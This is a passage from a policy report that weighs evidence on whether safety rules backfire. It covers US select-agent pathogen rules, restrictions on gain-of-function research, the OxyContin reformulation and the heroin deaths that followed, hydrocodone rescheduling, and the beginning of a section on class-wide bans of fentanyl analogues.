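Still, scientists could point to delays the rules had caused. Some told Casman that paperwork had doubled the time their projects took, and that research money was going to cameras, guards and walls. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, told Grant that in 1998 she was cleared to enter its highest-security laboratory in about a month, but that a newcomer now waited six to nine months just to start training in a lower-security one. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research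 Progress* (Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, 2012) gives a range of 3 to 24 months for federal background investigations, depending on the clearance. But the Army and other agencies had added requirements of their own, so the select agent laws caused only part of these delays.

In a second attempt to measure the loss, the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman (2010), in *Microbial threat lists*, compared the number of papers on two parts of the anthrax bacterium that help it cause disease. Scientists could study its toxins using a weakened strain that was exempt from the rules. To study its capsule, an outer coating that is also a possible vaccine ingredient, they needed a strain covered by the rules. A search found 1,049 papers on the toxins and 171 on the capsule. Casadevall and Relman attribute the gap to the rules and call it tenfold, though by their numbers it is about sixfold.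 They did not separate papers from before and after the rules, so scientists may have already preferred to study the toxins before the rules existed.

In one case, the US government accepted that listing an agent could hinder efforts to control it. It removed the fungus that causes soybean rust from its list of regulated pathogens, partly because farmers urgently needed research on managing the disease.

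### Destroyed collections

Microbiologists keep collections of strains, sometimes for decades, because a sample that seems unimportant today may later help explain an outbreak. Once possession required registration, a laboratory with a listed microbe had to register, transfer the microbe, or destroy it. A laboratory that registered had to pay for security and background checks for as long as it kept the microbe. To transfer the microbe, it had to find a registered laboratory that wanted it and arrange the paperwork and special transport. Destroying the microbe cost almost nothing and ended the legal risk.

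A graduate student at the University of Connecticut faced prison and large fines for keeping anthrax samples he should have destroyed, according to Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*. The law therefore gave scientists with no money for compliance a perverse incentive to destroy useful samples.

When the government added a bacterium that makes grass poisonous to sheep to its list of controlled pathogens, Anne Vidaver, a plant pathologist at the University of Nebraska, could not get the funding to comply, so she destroyed her cultures, according to KUNC's *Curbs on Pathogens Pose Dilemma for Scientists* (2011). A government laboratory had duplicates, but she knew of colleagues who had destroyed unique samples. Casadevall and Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, surveyed American microbiologists and documented 13 cases in which someone had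 destroyed viruses, bacteria or fungi. Imperiale said that the survey could not show how common the practice was and might have missed many cases.

The CDC replied that it helped scientists transfer microbes, had taken in several collections, and had often helped pay for shipping. Casadevall answered that most busy doctors and researchers still lacked the time to arrange transfers. A hospital that finds a select agent in a patient's sample, for example, has only a few days to send the agent to a registered laboratory or destroy it. Morse adds that a lack of steady funding had also led to the loss of collections before the rules, and nobody knows how many. The 13 episodes show that the incentive worked as critics feared, but without that number it is unclear how much the incentive increased the losses.

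The most famous destroyed collection is weaker evidence than people often suppose. Iowa State University destroyed its anthrax cultures, some dating from the 1920s, on October 11, 2001, according to the Iowa State Daily's *Ames anthrax famous, but strain from other state*, or on October 12, according to CNN (2001). The PATRIOT Act became law two weeks after the destruction, and the law that required registration eight months after it, so neither can have caused it.

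News reports wrongly claimed that the anthrax in the attacks came from Iowa State University, and the governor ordered extra security. State police guarded the building day and night until the samples were destroyed, according to the Iowa State Daily's *Officials don't regret destroying their anthrax sample*. Three veterinary college officials decided to destroy the samples, after requesting that someone ask the FBI and the CDC whether the cultures mattered to the investigation. The university was responding to publicity and the burden of guarding the samples. The registration rules later put other laboratories in a similar position.

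*The Ames strain* (O'Rourke, 2001) reported that Iowa State did not have the Ames strain at the time, so destroying its collection did not deprive investigators of a possible source of the attack. Wikipedia's *2001 anthrax attacks* states that the destruction hampered the investigation, and it may have done so indirectly. To judge whether two samples share an origin, investigators need to know how much anthrax strains vary genetically, and old collections help to establish that. Casadevall and Relman make this argument about collections in general and add that vaccine researchers also need varied samples. Nobody has shown that a destroyed collection would have solved a case or produced a vaccine.

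### Live anthrax in samples labeled dead

In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had sent out live anthrax in samples that were supposed to be dead. Laboratories use dead samples for tasks such as checking detection equipment. The shipments had gone on for about a decade and reached laboratories in the United States and abroad. No known illnesses resulted.

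Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) explain in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* that the select agent rules excluded dead material but set no standard for making sure that it was dead. Once a laboratory classified a sample as dead, the laboratory that received it did not need to register, check its staff or treat the sample as dangerous. When Dugway mistakenly classified live samples as dead, none of these safeguards applied.

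The shipments exposed a serious gap in the rules, but they don't show that the rules increased risk, because Dugway could have made the same mistake without them. The rules could have increased risk by encouraging laboratories to order exempt samples instead of live ones, but that displacement would normally be toward something much safer. If almost all the exempt samples are dead, the hazard ratio is close to zero, and the few live ones would have to be extraordinarily dangerous to cancel the benefit.

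In 2017 the government closed this gap too. Laboratories must now show that their own method of killing an agent works, test the result and keep records. Berger and colleagues note that the accompanying guidance calls for a remaining risk "as low as realistically possible" but gives no number, and that biosafety committees have asked what the phrase means.

### Microbes in nature and the threat from insiders

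Security rules for laboratories can do little about microbes that also live in the wild. Casadevall and Relman accept that the list helps for smallpox virus, which no longer circulates, and for agents that are hard to find in nature, but argue that it cannot stop a determined person with the right training from finding some of the others. Morse agrees and says the rules may give "a false sense of security" in those cases.

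A false sense of security increases risk only if someone relaxes another precaution because of it. Neither work gives an example of a health department that cut its disease surveillance, or a police force that stopped looking for would-be attackers, because the list existed. Both works do show that the rules offer less protection against some agents than against others, but the weaker protection still has some value. The Ohio man who bought plague bacteria in 1995 was trained in microbiology but still chose to order them from a supplier, which suggests that convenience matters. The rules also give police a reason to intervene before anyone is hurt, since they no longer have to prove what an unregistered owner intended.

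Congress wrote the 2001 and 2002 laws mainly to keep dangerous microbes away from outsiders, but the FBI later concluded that the letters were sent by an insider, Bruce Ivins, who had worked at the Army's infectious disease institute for about 30 years. The National Research Council's review found that the scientific evidence alone did not establish that the spores came from his laboratory. If the FBI was right, though, the attacker was an experienced scientist with authorized access, who could easily pass a records check for convictions, drug use and similar warning signs. The rules only began requiring laboratories with Tier 1 agents to assess their staff's suitability continually and train them to report suspicious behavior in 2012, four years after the FBI identified Ivins.

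The number of insiders may also have grown, as increased government spending brought more institutions into the field and new scientists passed through it. The rules themselves tended to reduce the number. Berger and colleagues found that many laboratories had limited the number of people with access to save money. Others had given up their registration, including public health and veterinary laboratories that might be needed to identify a disease in an emergency. These changes reduced the opportunities for theft, but also the number of people trained to respond to an outbreak. Berger and colleagues spoke with a limited number of institutions and did not try to measure either effect.

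### Why the net effect is unknown

The security record under the rules is good. Laboratories must report any theft, loss or release of a select agent, and Morse describes a review of the 727 reports they filed from 2004 to 2010. None concerned theft, 88 concerned possible losses, and 639 concerned releases, which are a safety problem rather than a security one. Laboratories made 3,412 transfers during those years. Investigators confirmed one loss, a fungus that went missing in transit, and the FBI concluded that a commercial shipping facility had destroyed it.

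These figures cannot show how many thefts the rules prevented, because no comparable record exists from before the rules and laboratories can report only the thefts they notice. But the figures are evidence against any claim that the rules made theft common or shipping unreliable.

In a survey of investigators working under the rules by Victoria Sutton, a law professor at Texas Tech University, 93.4 percent said that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the background check as the most effective part of the program. The survey would tend to miss people who had already left the field. Many respondents also feared that breaking a rule by accident would damage their careers. In Social Science Space's *Scared Straight Evidence Makes for Better Biosecurity Rules* (2016), Sutton warns that researchers were too worried about this to concentrate on working safely. If so, the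 rules distracted them from safety, but the survey measured worry rather than accidents.

The rules could increase total harm in two ways. They could lead to more attacks, but this is unlikely. Someone who cannot get an agent from a laboratory may look elsewhere, but that is harder, and some people will give up. The lost research could also lead to more deaths in future outbreaks than the rules prevent by stopping attacks. Testing this would require estimates of how many attacks the rules prevented and how many lives the missing research would have saved, and neither estimate exists. A comparison with Germany, which kept its older biosafety laws after 2001 and did not add American-style security rules, cannot show which approach is safer, because neither country has had a lethal anthrax attack since. The loss of research per dollar is in the middle grade of evidence, with some doubt about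 how much of it the rules caused. The claim that the rules left people in greater danger remains untested.

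## Restrictions on gain-of-function research

The select agent rules control who may keep certain dangerous microbes. Since 2014 the US government has also restricted what scientists may do to some microbes with federal money. In biology, "gain of function" means any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and most such research is uncontroversial. The policy debate concerns the small share that could make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity, so that an accident or a theft might start an epidemic. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) traces the public argument to 2011 and two federally funded studies of H5N1 bird flu.

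Supporters of restrictions argue that an escaped pathogen could kill people anywhere, including many who never agreed to the risk, and that the research has produced little to justify it. Defenders reply that viruses mutate anyway, and that knowing which changes are dangerous helps health agencies prepare. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the literature and interviewed eight experts for *High Risk Research* (2026). Seven said the research poses safety and security risks. Four said it had helped produce vaccines or treatments, and four disagreed. GAO found no literature identifying an outbreak that had definitely come from such research, although one expert considered COVID-19 to be one "beyond a reasonable doubt". The first section's h, the expected harm of a project, and L, the protection lost by stopping it, are therefore both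 guesses here.

### From a pause to a ban

In October 2014, after the H5N1 dispute and several unrelated accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The infectious disease institute at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered. When the pause ended in December 2017, the NIH's director, Francis Collins, said that it had halted 21 projects and that the agency had later exempted ten of them.

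The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department, then introduced a review framework. A department-level group had to weigh the risks and benefits before the NIH could fund work expected to create or use an enhanced version of a potential pandemic pathogen. No other department set up such a process. According to GAO, the NIH had referred four projects by July 2025. Three became acceptable after changes, and the fourth received no funding.

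A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025. Instead, on May 5, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was in place. In June, NIH (2025) announced that it would end support for such projects in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend all others. Grantees had less than two weeks to report any projects the agency had missed, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'*. Senator Rand Paul, who had long campaigned for independent review of this research, welcomed the move.

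The new policy came out on July 28, 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules
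- weakening immunity to the agent, or the effect of a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or re-creating an extinct or eradicated agent

The ban applies only if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals. A project that merely could lead to one of the seven outcomes goes to a single new government-wide review board, which checks that the work stays outside the ban. Earlier rules covered listed agents or pathogens that might cause a pandemic, but this rule covers any agent that can cause harm. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

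The government was supposed to set up the board in October 2026 and issue guidance to institutions by mid-November. Institutions have until January 2027 to set up their own review committees. Under *NIH's USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research (2026)*, projects the agency had already flagged would stay paused until its own requirements were ready. As of early December, there was no clear public sign that NIH had issued those requirements or that the suspensions had ended, so the ban is formally in place, but its review system may not be working yet.

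### Did the work move abroad?

Critics have warned since the first pause that scientists would take restricted experiments to countries with weaker rules, or pay for them with private money. Both are possible. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal funding conditions generally don't apply to private research, and cites a consultancy's estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Some high-containment laboratories abroad are also less well equipped than others. But the report says only that restrictions "could encourage" a move, which is not evidence that any research moved.

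The claim should be fairly easy to test, because the 2014 pause affected so few projects. A researcher could find out whether the teams behind the eleven projects that got no exception waited, changed subject, found another funder or passed the work to a foreign partner. No such study appears to exist. Counting risky papers by country would be a poor substitute, because China and other countries were expanding their laboratories for unrelated reasons.

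Confirming that a project moved would not be enough to show that the pause increased total harm. If two of the eleven projects had moved, the share that moved (d) would be 2/11, and each would have had to become more than five and a half times as dangerous before the pause increased total harm. This could happen if a team went from an excellent laboratory to a careless one. Nobody has measured d for this pause, let alone k, the factor by which moving made a project more dangerous.

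### The Wuhan grant

The best-known case of US-funded virus research in China began before the pause, so the pause cannot have sent it there. The NIH began funding the project, a study of bat coronaviruses by the New York nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance, in June 2014, four months earlier. The Wuhan Institute of Virology was a partner from the start.

People dispute whether the pause should have stopped EcoHealth's experiments with modified bat coronaviruses. In 2016 the NIH asked EcoHealth about the experiments and decided that they fell outside the pause, on the condition that the researchers stop and report if a modified virus grew much better than the original. A study published that year showed that modified viruses could infect human cells. Critics say the pause should have covered this work, and that HHS should later have reviewed it under the 2017 framework. Others answer that the original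 virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not made it more transmissible. According to the Congressional Research Service, the NIH reportedly concluded that the project did not meet the criteria of either policy.

In October 2021 the NIH told Congress that mice infected with one modified virus had become sicker than mice infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. EcoHealth said it had reported the result in 2018. Whether officials restricted the right research and whether EcoHealth complied with the conditions therefore remain disputed. The origin of COVID-19 is a separate, unresolved question. In December 2024 the majority on a House subcommittee concluded that a laboratory or research accident was likely, while the minority held that a natural origin was also still plausible.

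### Avoiding review by classification

The Wuhan dispute better supports a different complaint, that risky projects escape review because of how they are classified. Under the pause and the 2017 framework, whether the rules covered an experiment depended on its expected results, and the scientists who wanted to do the work and the agency that wanted to fund it often made that prediction.

From late 2017 to mid-2024, the NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the most closely watched agents and toxins, and it referred four projects in total for department-level review. A narrow definition should lead to few referrals, because most of that research would not have produced an enhanced pandemic pathogen.

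GAO also reports that, before a referral, a committee at the infectious disease institute decided whether a proposal needed department-level review and could let researchers modify or remove the part that triggered it. The framework works if a team drops a dangerous experiment to avoid the review, but fails if the team rewrites the description and runs the same experiment. The public record doesn't distinguish these outcomes, partly because HHS has not published how many projects, if any, researchers withdrew after a referral.

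There is one documented case of officials narrowing a list of projects. After the 2025 order, the NIH's leaders asked the infectious disease institute to identify every project that might fall under the new definition. The staff did so, but then removed the projects they judged not to be dangerous. The NIH called this inappropriate in a statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. Its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered the staff to submit the full list. Classification therefore affected which projects faced suspension. Removing the projects was evasion only if the staff's judgments were wrong, and the NIH's statement did not show that any particular project was dangerous.

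The 2026 policy is meant to limit this discretion. Researchers must state in writing whether their work meets the definitions, an official at their institution must certify the application, and each year the new board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that work does not meet the definitions. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH's current director, has argued that funding agencies will no longer be assessing their own work. Brenna Doran, an infection prevention consultant quoted in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026), asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. Self-interested classification is a reasonable answer, although nobody has shown how common it was.

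### Low-risk work caught by broad wording

The best-supported claim is that the restrictions stop research with little potential to cause an epidemic. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news story in *Science*, reports that the NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025 and that about half involved tuberculosis. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among more than 40 suspended. The group also reports that Memoli, in a letter to the White House, flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

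Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it, so scientists don't generally expect it to cause a sudden pandemic. Some of the suspended tuberculosis projects could still deserve scrutiny, since a treatment-resistant strain would endanger laboratory staff and their contacts. The danger is less clear in other suspended projects, which studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses and did not use the pathogens directly.

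The order clearly caused the suspensions, because the NIH stopped the projects by name under it. But its wording was only part of the cause. The institute's staff had read the same definition and produced a shorter list, and the agency's leaders chose to pause everything that might qualify. A pause of a few weeks while experts sorted the list would have done little harm, but the 40 projects were still suspended more than a year later.

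The 2026 *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from ASPR, the office that coordinates department-level reviews at HHS, describes the policy as "a single, clear standard". That description is hard to reconcile with the text. A "substantial risk" of a listed outcome brings a ban and a "non-trivial likelihood" brings a review, but the policy puts no number on either. A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. Two careful reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the same experiment is banned.

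Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls on this research, says the ways officials might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the government intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. She points out that scientists often can't predict an experiment's result, which is why they run it. The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would impede the response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead.

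The penalties make the vagueness matter more. A researcher who fails to recognize and report an unexpected dangerous result can lose current funding and be ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Nobody faces a comparable penalty for abandoning a harmless project. Scientists may therefore avoid any research close to what the rules restrict. So far this is a prediction, because the record of suspensions covers only projects the government stopped, and nobody has counted those that scientists never proposed.

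### Foreign and private research under the 2026 policy

The policy blocks some ways for research to move abroad but leaves others open. It bans federal funding for any life sciences research, even harmless research, in a country of concern or by a person or institution of concern outside the United States. Before funding research elsewhere abroad, an agency must assess the risk and the quality of local oversight. Foreign governments can still fund dangerous research themselves. When the United States withdraws its funding, it also gives up the conditions attached to its grants, such as the one the NIH imposed on EcoHealth in 2016, though the dispute over that condition suggests they had limited value.

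Privately funded research remains the larger gap. An institution that takes federal life sciences money must identify risky projects funded from other sources and report them every year, but the policy does not forbid those projects. The government only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight, and warns that failing to do so may affect their eligibility for it later. According to the policy, a complete ban would need new legislation. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft biosafety policy that would extend the agency's safety rules to all biohazard research at institutions it funds, whoever pays for the work. That would make it harder for a university to avoid the rules by moving a project from a federal grant to a private donor. A company that takes no federal money would still be outside both policies, though the select agent rules would apply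 if it used a listed microbe.

The evidence that restrictions on gain-of-function research push dangerous work elsewhere is among the weakest for any case in this report, although people often cite the case as a warning of that effect. The claim gets the lowest grade of evidence, as does the claim that misclassification has let dangerous projects through. The claim that the restrictions halted lower-risk research gets the middle grade, because 40 suspended projects can be counted. Nobody has shown that losing this research has made anyone less safe, or that the restrictions have prevented an accident.

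## Tighter limits on prescription opioids

Nobody can count the outbreaks that laboratory rules have prevented, but researchers can check whether restricting one drug saved lives or only changed which drug killed people, because American death certificates usually name the drugs involved in an overdose. Opioids include heroin as well as prescription painkillers such as oxycodone and hydrocodone. They relieve severe pain, but they are addictive, and a large dose can stop a person's breathing. US deaths from prescription opioids nearly quadrupled between 1999 and 2010. Reducing the supply should protect people who are not yet addicted, but someone who is already dependent may look for another opioid.

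OxyContin, a painkiller that Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996, contains a large dose of oxycodone and releases it over 12 hours. People who misused it often crushed the pill and swallowed, snorted or injected the powder to get the whole dose at once. In April 2010 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a version that turns gummy when crushed. Purdue stopped shipping the old pill on August 5 and shipped only the new one from August 9. OxyContin's legal category and price stayed the same, and people could still misuse it by swallowing too many pills.

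The other measure was a legal restriction on medicines such as Vicodin, which combine hydrocodone with another painkiller and were then the most widely prescribed opioid painkillers in the country. US law sorts drugs with a potential for abuse into five schedules, and Schedule II is the strictest for drugs that doctors may prescribe. On October 6, 2014, the Drug Enforcement Administration moved these medicines from Schedule III to Schedule II. Doctors could now prescribe them in fewer circumstances, and patients needed a new prescription for every refill. Prescriptions for these medicines fell by 26 percent between June 2013 and June 2015.

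### How researchers linked heroin deaths to the new pill

Heroin deaths more than tripled between 2010 and 2014, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. The new OxyContin reached every state at once, so researchers could not compare states with and without it. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, instead compared states with high and low rates of OxyContin misuse, since the change should matter more where misuse was common. In a national survey covering 2004 to 2009, the share of people who had misused OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26 percent in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island.

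Before 2010, heroin deaths were no more common in states with high OxyContin misuse than in other states, and were not rising faster there. From 2011, they rose faster in the high-misuse states. For each extra percentage point of earlier misuse, OxyContin misuse fell by 0.8 points and heroin deaths in 2013 were higher by 2.5 per 100,000. Few states differ by a full percentage point. A more typical difference of about a quarter of a point implies roughly 0.6 extra heroin deaths per 100,000, compared with an average of 1.1 before the change.

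Alpert and colleagues estimate that the new pill caused as much as 80 percent of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The heroin death rate doubled in that period, but their estimates imply that it would have risen only 21 percent if nobody had misused OxyContin. No state had a misuse rate close to zero, so the figure is an extrapolation.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) looked at timing instead in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*. They fitted one curve to the heroin death rate before a given month and another to the rate after it, and repeated this for every month from 2009 to 2011 to find where the trend changed most clearly. The best fit was September 2010, the month after the reformulation. Oxycodone shipments stopped growing in the third quarter of 2010, but none of the seven other opioids they checked showed a statistically significant downward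 break in that quarter, so a general crackdown on painkillers is an unlikely explanation.

The heroin supply was already growing when the new pill was introduced, and both may have contributed to the heroin epidemic. After inflation, the price of a pure gram fell from more than $3,000 in 1981 to less than $500 in 2012, and Mexican suppliers had begun delivering to suburbs and rural areas. Cheap heroin probably made it easier to switch from OxyContin. Wilson Compton and two colleagues argued in a 2016 review that the new pill was not the main cause of the epidemic because heroin use had started rising earlier. But a gradual rise does not explain a sharp break in 2010, and Alpert and colleagues found that heroin prices did not fall faster where OxyContin misuse had been high.

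The effects of a crackdown in Florida are harder to separate from those of the new pill. Clinics there, known as pill mills, sold opioids to visitors from many eastern states until a series of measures shut many of them down, mostly in the second half of 2011. Evans and colleagues found that the clearest break in heroin deaths came in October 2011 in states whose residents had probably used the clinics, and in August 2010 in the other states. They estimate that the crackdown explains at most a quarter of the increase in the first group. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, a study of West Virginia, likewise found that overdose patterns changed closer in time to a 2011 fall in opioid shipments than to the arrival of the new pill. The new pill very likely started the national rise in heroin deaths, but 80 percent is best treated as an upper limit.

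### Did heroin deaths cancel the gain?

Alpert and colleagues found that for each percentage point of earlier misuse, deaths involving only oxycodone and similar opioids fell by about 2.7 per 100,000, close to the 2.5 extra heroin deaths, though the 2.7 estimate is imprecise. They found no significant change in total overdose deaths, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 4 fewer deaths to 7 more, so the data are also consistent with a substantial fall or rise.

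Evans and colleagues state the result more strongly, writing that "each prevented opioid death was replaced with a heroin death." Their detailed results are more mixed. They divided the states into four groups by how much oxycodone each had received and how many heroin deaths each had recorded in 2008 and 2009. They used heroin deaths as a proxy for how easily people could buy heroin. The table shows how the growth of monthly death rates changed after August 2010, using data up to 2012. A value of +0.49 means that the increase in the death rate from one month to the next was larger than before by 0.49 deaths per 10 million people.

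| Oxycodone shipments and heroin availability before 2010 | Heroin deaths | Other opioid deaths | Deaths from either | Heroin increase divided by other opioid decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxycodone, low heroin | +0.08 | −0.54 | −0.45 | 0.15 |
| High oxycodone, low heroin | +0.24 | −0.96 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| Low oxycodone, high heroin | +0.10 | −0.56 | −0.44 | 0.18 |
| High oxycodone, high heroin | +0.49 | −0.35 | +0.10 | 1.4 |

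The last column, calculated from the others, gives d·k in the first section's formula, so a value above 1 means total harm rose. By this measure, heroin deaths cancelled only a quarter of the gain in states with a lot of oxycodone and little heroin, but more than all of it in states with a lot of both.

Evans and colleagues estimate that 0.5 percent of heroin users die of an overdose each year, compared with 0.15 percent of recreational painkiller users, which puts k at roughly 3.3. At that ratio, the change increases deaths if heroin use replaces more than 30 percent of the misuse it stops. The share implied by the table is about 8 percent in states with a lot of oxycodone and little heroin, and about 42 percent in states with a lot of both. These shares are only illustrative, because people who crushed or injected OxyContin were probably in more danger than the average recreational user,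 which would make k lower and the shares higher.

The increase in the last group is too small to distinguish from zero, although the difference between the two high-oxycodone groups is statistically significant. The calculation also counts the whole slowdown in other opioid deaths as an effect of the new pill. Those deaths slowed considerably even in states that had received less oxycodone, so other measures may have helped. If they did, the pill's own benefit was smaller, and heroin deaths offset a larger share of it. A full offset is the best single description of the national effect on overdose deaths in the first few years, but the new pill probably reduced deaths where heroin was hard to find and may have increased them where it was easy to find.

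### Hepatitis C and later overdoses

Hepatitis C is a virus that damages the liver and spreads when people share needles. The new pill was harder to inject, but many people who switched to heroin injected that instead. *A transitioning epidemic* (Powell, Alpert and Pacula, 2019) used data from 2004 to 2015 and found that after the change, infections rose by 222 percent in states with above-median OxyContin misuse and by 75 percent in the rest. The rates in the two groups had not differed significantly before 2010, according to The Hospitalist's *Vigilance is imperative*.

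Powell and colleagues also split the states into two groups by misuse of painkillers other than OxyContin. AJMC's *Abuse-Deterrent Version of OxyContin Driving Spike in Hepatitis C Infection* reports that infections grew at nearly the same rate in both groups, which suggests that OxyContin in particular was responsible. The researchers accept that cheap heroin from Mexico may have contributed separately to the national rise. The infection counts include people who injected any drug, so the rise linked to the new pill is a net increase, after accounting for any infections it prevented.

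The reformulation of OxyContin also appears to have left total overdose deaths roughly unchanged at first and increased them later. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2020) extended the comparison of states to 2017. By then, each additional percentage point in a state's earlier rate of OxyContin misuse was associated with 20.4 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people. The national misuse rate had been 0.57 percent, which implies about 11.6 additional deaths per 100,000 nationally (0.57 × 20.4), enough to more than double the overdose death rate predicted without the new pill. The same calculation for 2013 gives only 1.7 additional deaths per 100,000.

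Most of the later growth involved fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid that suppliers mixed into heroin and other drugs. Powell and Pacula argue that the new pill enlarged the illegal market and gave suppliers a reason to look for cheaper ingredients. But their method adjusts only for painkiller misuse in general, then attributes to the new pill any later difference between states that correlates with earlier OxyContin misuse. If trafficking routes brought fentanyl first to some of the states where OxyContin misuse had been high, the estimate is too high. Their calculation also implies that overdose deaths would have gradually fallen without the new pill, a result they acknowledge may come from extrapolating too far.

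Even so, this evidence earns the highest grade, though the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

### Online sales after the hydrocodone change

The evidence on hydrocodone concerns sales rather than deaths. Martin, Cunliffe and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of restricting the legal supply of prescription opioids*, studied 31 cryptomarkets, hidden online marketplaces where people buy drugs with currencies such as Bitcoin. They collected listings with software from September 2013 to July 2016 and estimated sales from customer reviews. By July 2016, prescription opioids made up 13.7 percent of drug sales by vendors in the United States, compared with the 6.7 percent expected from the trend before the stricter schedule.

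Martin and colleagues used vendors outside the United States as a comparison. Most were in Europe, particularly Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, and others were in Australia and Canada. Prescription opioids' share of these vendors' sales did not change significantly. US sales of prescription sedatives, stimulants and steroids did not change significantly either. A worldwide trend and a general move to buying medicines online are therefore unlikely explanations, but other American restrictions on opioids during those years could have had the same effect.

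There are other reasons for caution. The study measured shares of online sales, not their total, so it cannot show how much of the 26 percent fall in prescriptions reappeared online. The researchers knew where vendors said they were but not where buyers lived. Hydrocodone's share of online opioid sales did not clearly change, although it might have if former patients had simply gone online for the same medicine. Fentanyl, however, rose from the least purchased of the four main prescription opioids to the second most.

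The hazard ratio could therefore be very high for some buyers and low for others. Martin and colleagues cite studies in which people moved to weaker medicines containing codeine after the change, and others in which people moved to heroin or fentanyl. Switching from hydrocodone to codeine is probably safer, but switching to fentanyl is far more dangerous. Nobody has counted how many people made each switch, so the claim that the stricter schedule increased risk stays in the middle grade.

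### New users and access to treatment

The best argument for making pills harder to misuse is that the benefits may arrive later than the harms. People who are already addicted may switch to heroin, but others may never become addicted if they never learn to crush a pill. Alpert and colleagues accept this possibility. Evans and colleagues estimate that recreational use of painkillers fell by 17 percent from 2010 to 2014, and that the total number of people misusing painkillers or heroin probably fell too. But they roughly estimate that the new pill might eventually prevent only about 120 opioid and heroin deaths a year.

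Powell and Pacula looked for this benefit in records of people entering drug treatment for the first time. Up to 2017, first-time admissions for heroin grew faster in states where OxyContin misuse had been high, whereas fewer new addictions should have slowed that growth. This is not conclusive, because many people seek treatment years after they start using drugs, and admissions also depend on how many treatment places are available. But nobody has yet shown that the new pill prevented enough addiction to make up for the early switching.

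Access to treatment could also change the result. Alpert and colleagues describe a small survey of people in treatment, in which about a third said they had replaced OxyContin with other drugs after the change. Seventy percent of that third chose heroin, and only 3 percent said they had stopped misusing drugs. Rosalie Pacula, a co-author of three of these studies, told HCPLive that limits on supply should come with better access to drug treatment and more effort to find and treat diseases that spread through injection.

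In the formula, treatment would lower d, because fewer people who lost their usual supply would turn to heroin. That is plausible, but none of these studies compared outcomes in places with more and less treatment. The closest evidence is that the new pill did less good where heroin was easy to buy. Some restrictions on opioids, such as Australia's later limits on codeine, did not lead people to something worse.

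## Banning synthetic drugs by chemical family

Illegal drug makers don't need government approval to change their products, so when a government bans a synthetic drug, they can alter the molecule slightly and sell a variant that the law doesn't list. Fentanyl has many such variants, called analogues. Some are weaker than fentanyl, but carfentanil is about 100 times as potent.

US law traditionally dealt with these drugs one at a time. Schedule I, the strictest category, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) explains that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can permanently add a drug by its own order only after the health department has assessed eight factors, including how people abuse the drug and how it affects the body. The DEA can act faster in an emergency, but it still needs evidence about abuse of that particular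 drug. Since 1986 prosecutors have also been able to charge people who sell unlisted analogues, but they must prove in each case that the substance resembles a controlled drug in both structure and effect, and juries can disagree about the same substance. Sellers of a new variant therefore faced less legal risk for a time.

Class-wide scheduling bans a whole chemical family in advance. On February 6, 2018, the DEA temporarily placed in Schedule I every unlisted substance related to fentanyl by any of five kinds of structural change. The definition may cover thousands of substances, including some that nobody has made yet. Congress later extended the order, and the HALT Fentanyl Act made it permanent in July 2025. China, then a main source of the fentanyl reaching the United States, introduced its own class ban on May 1, 2019, after US officials pressed for one.

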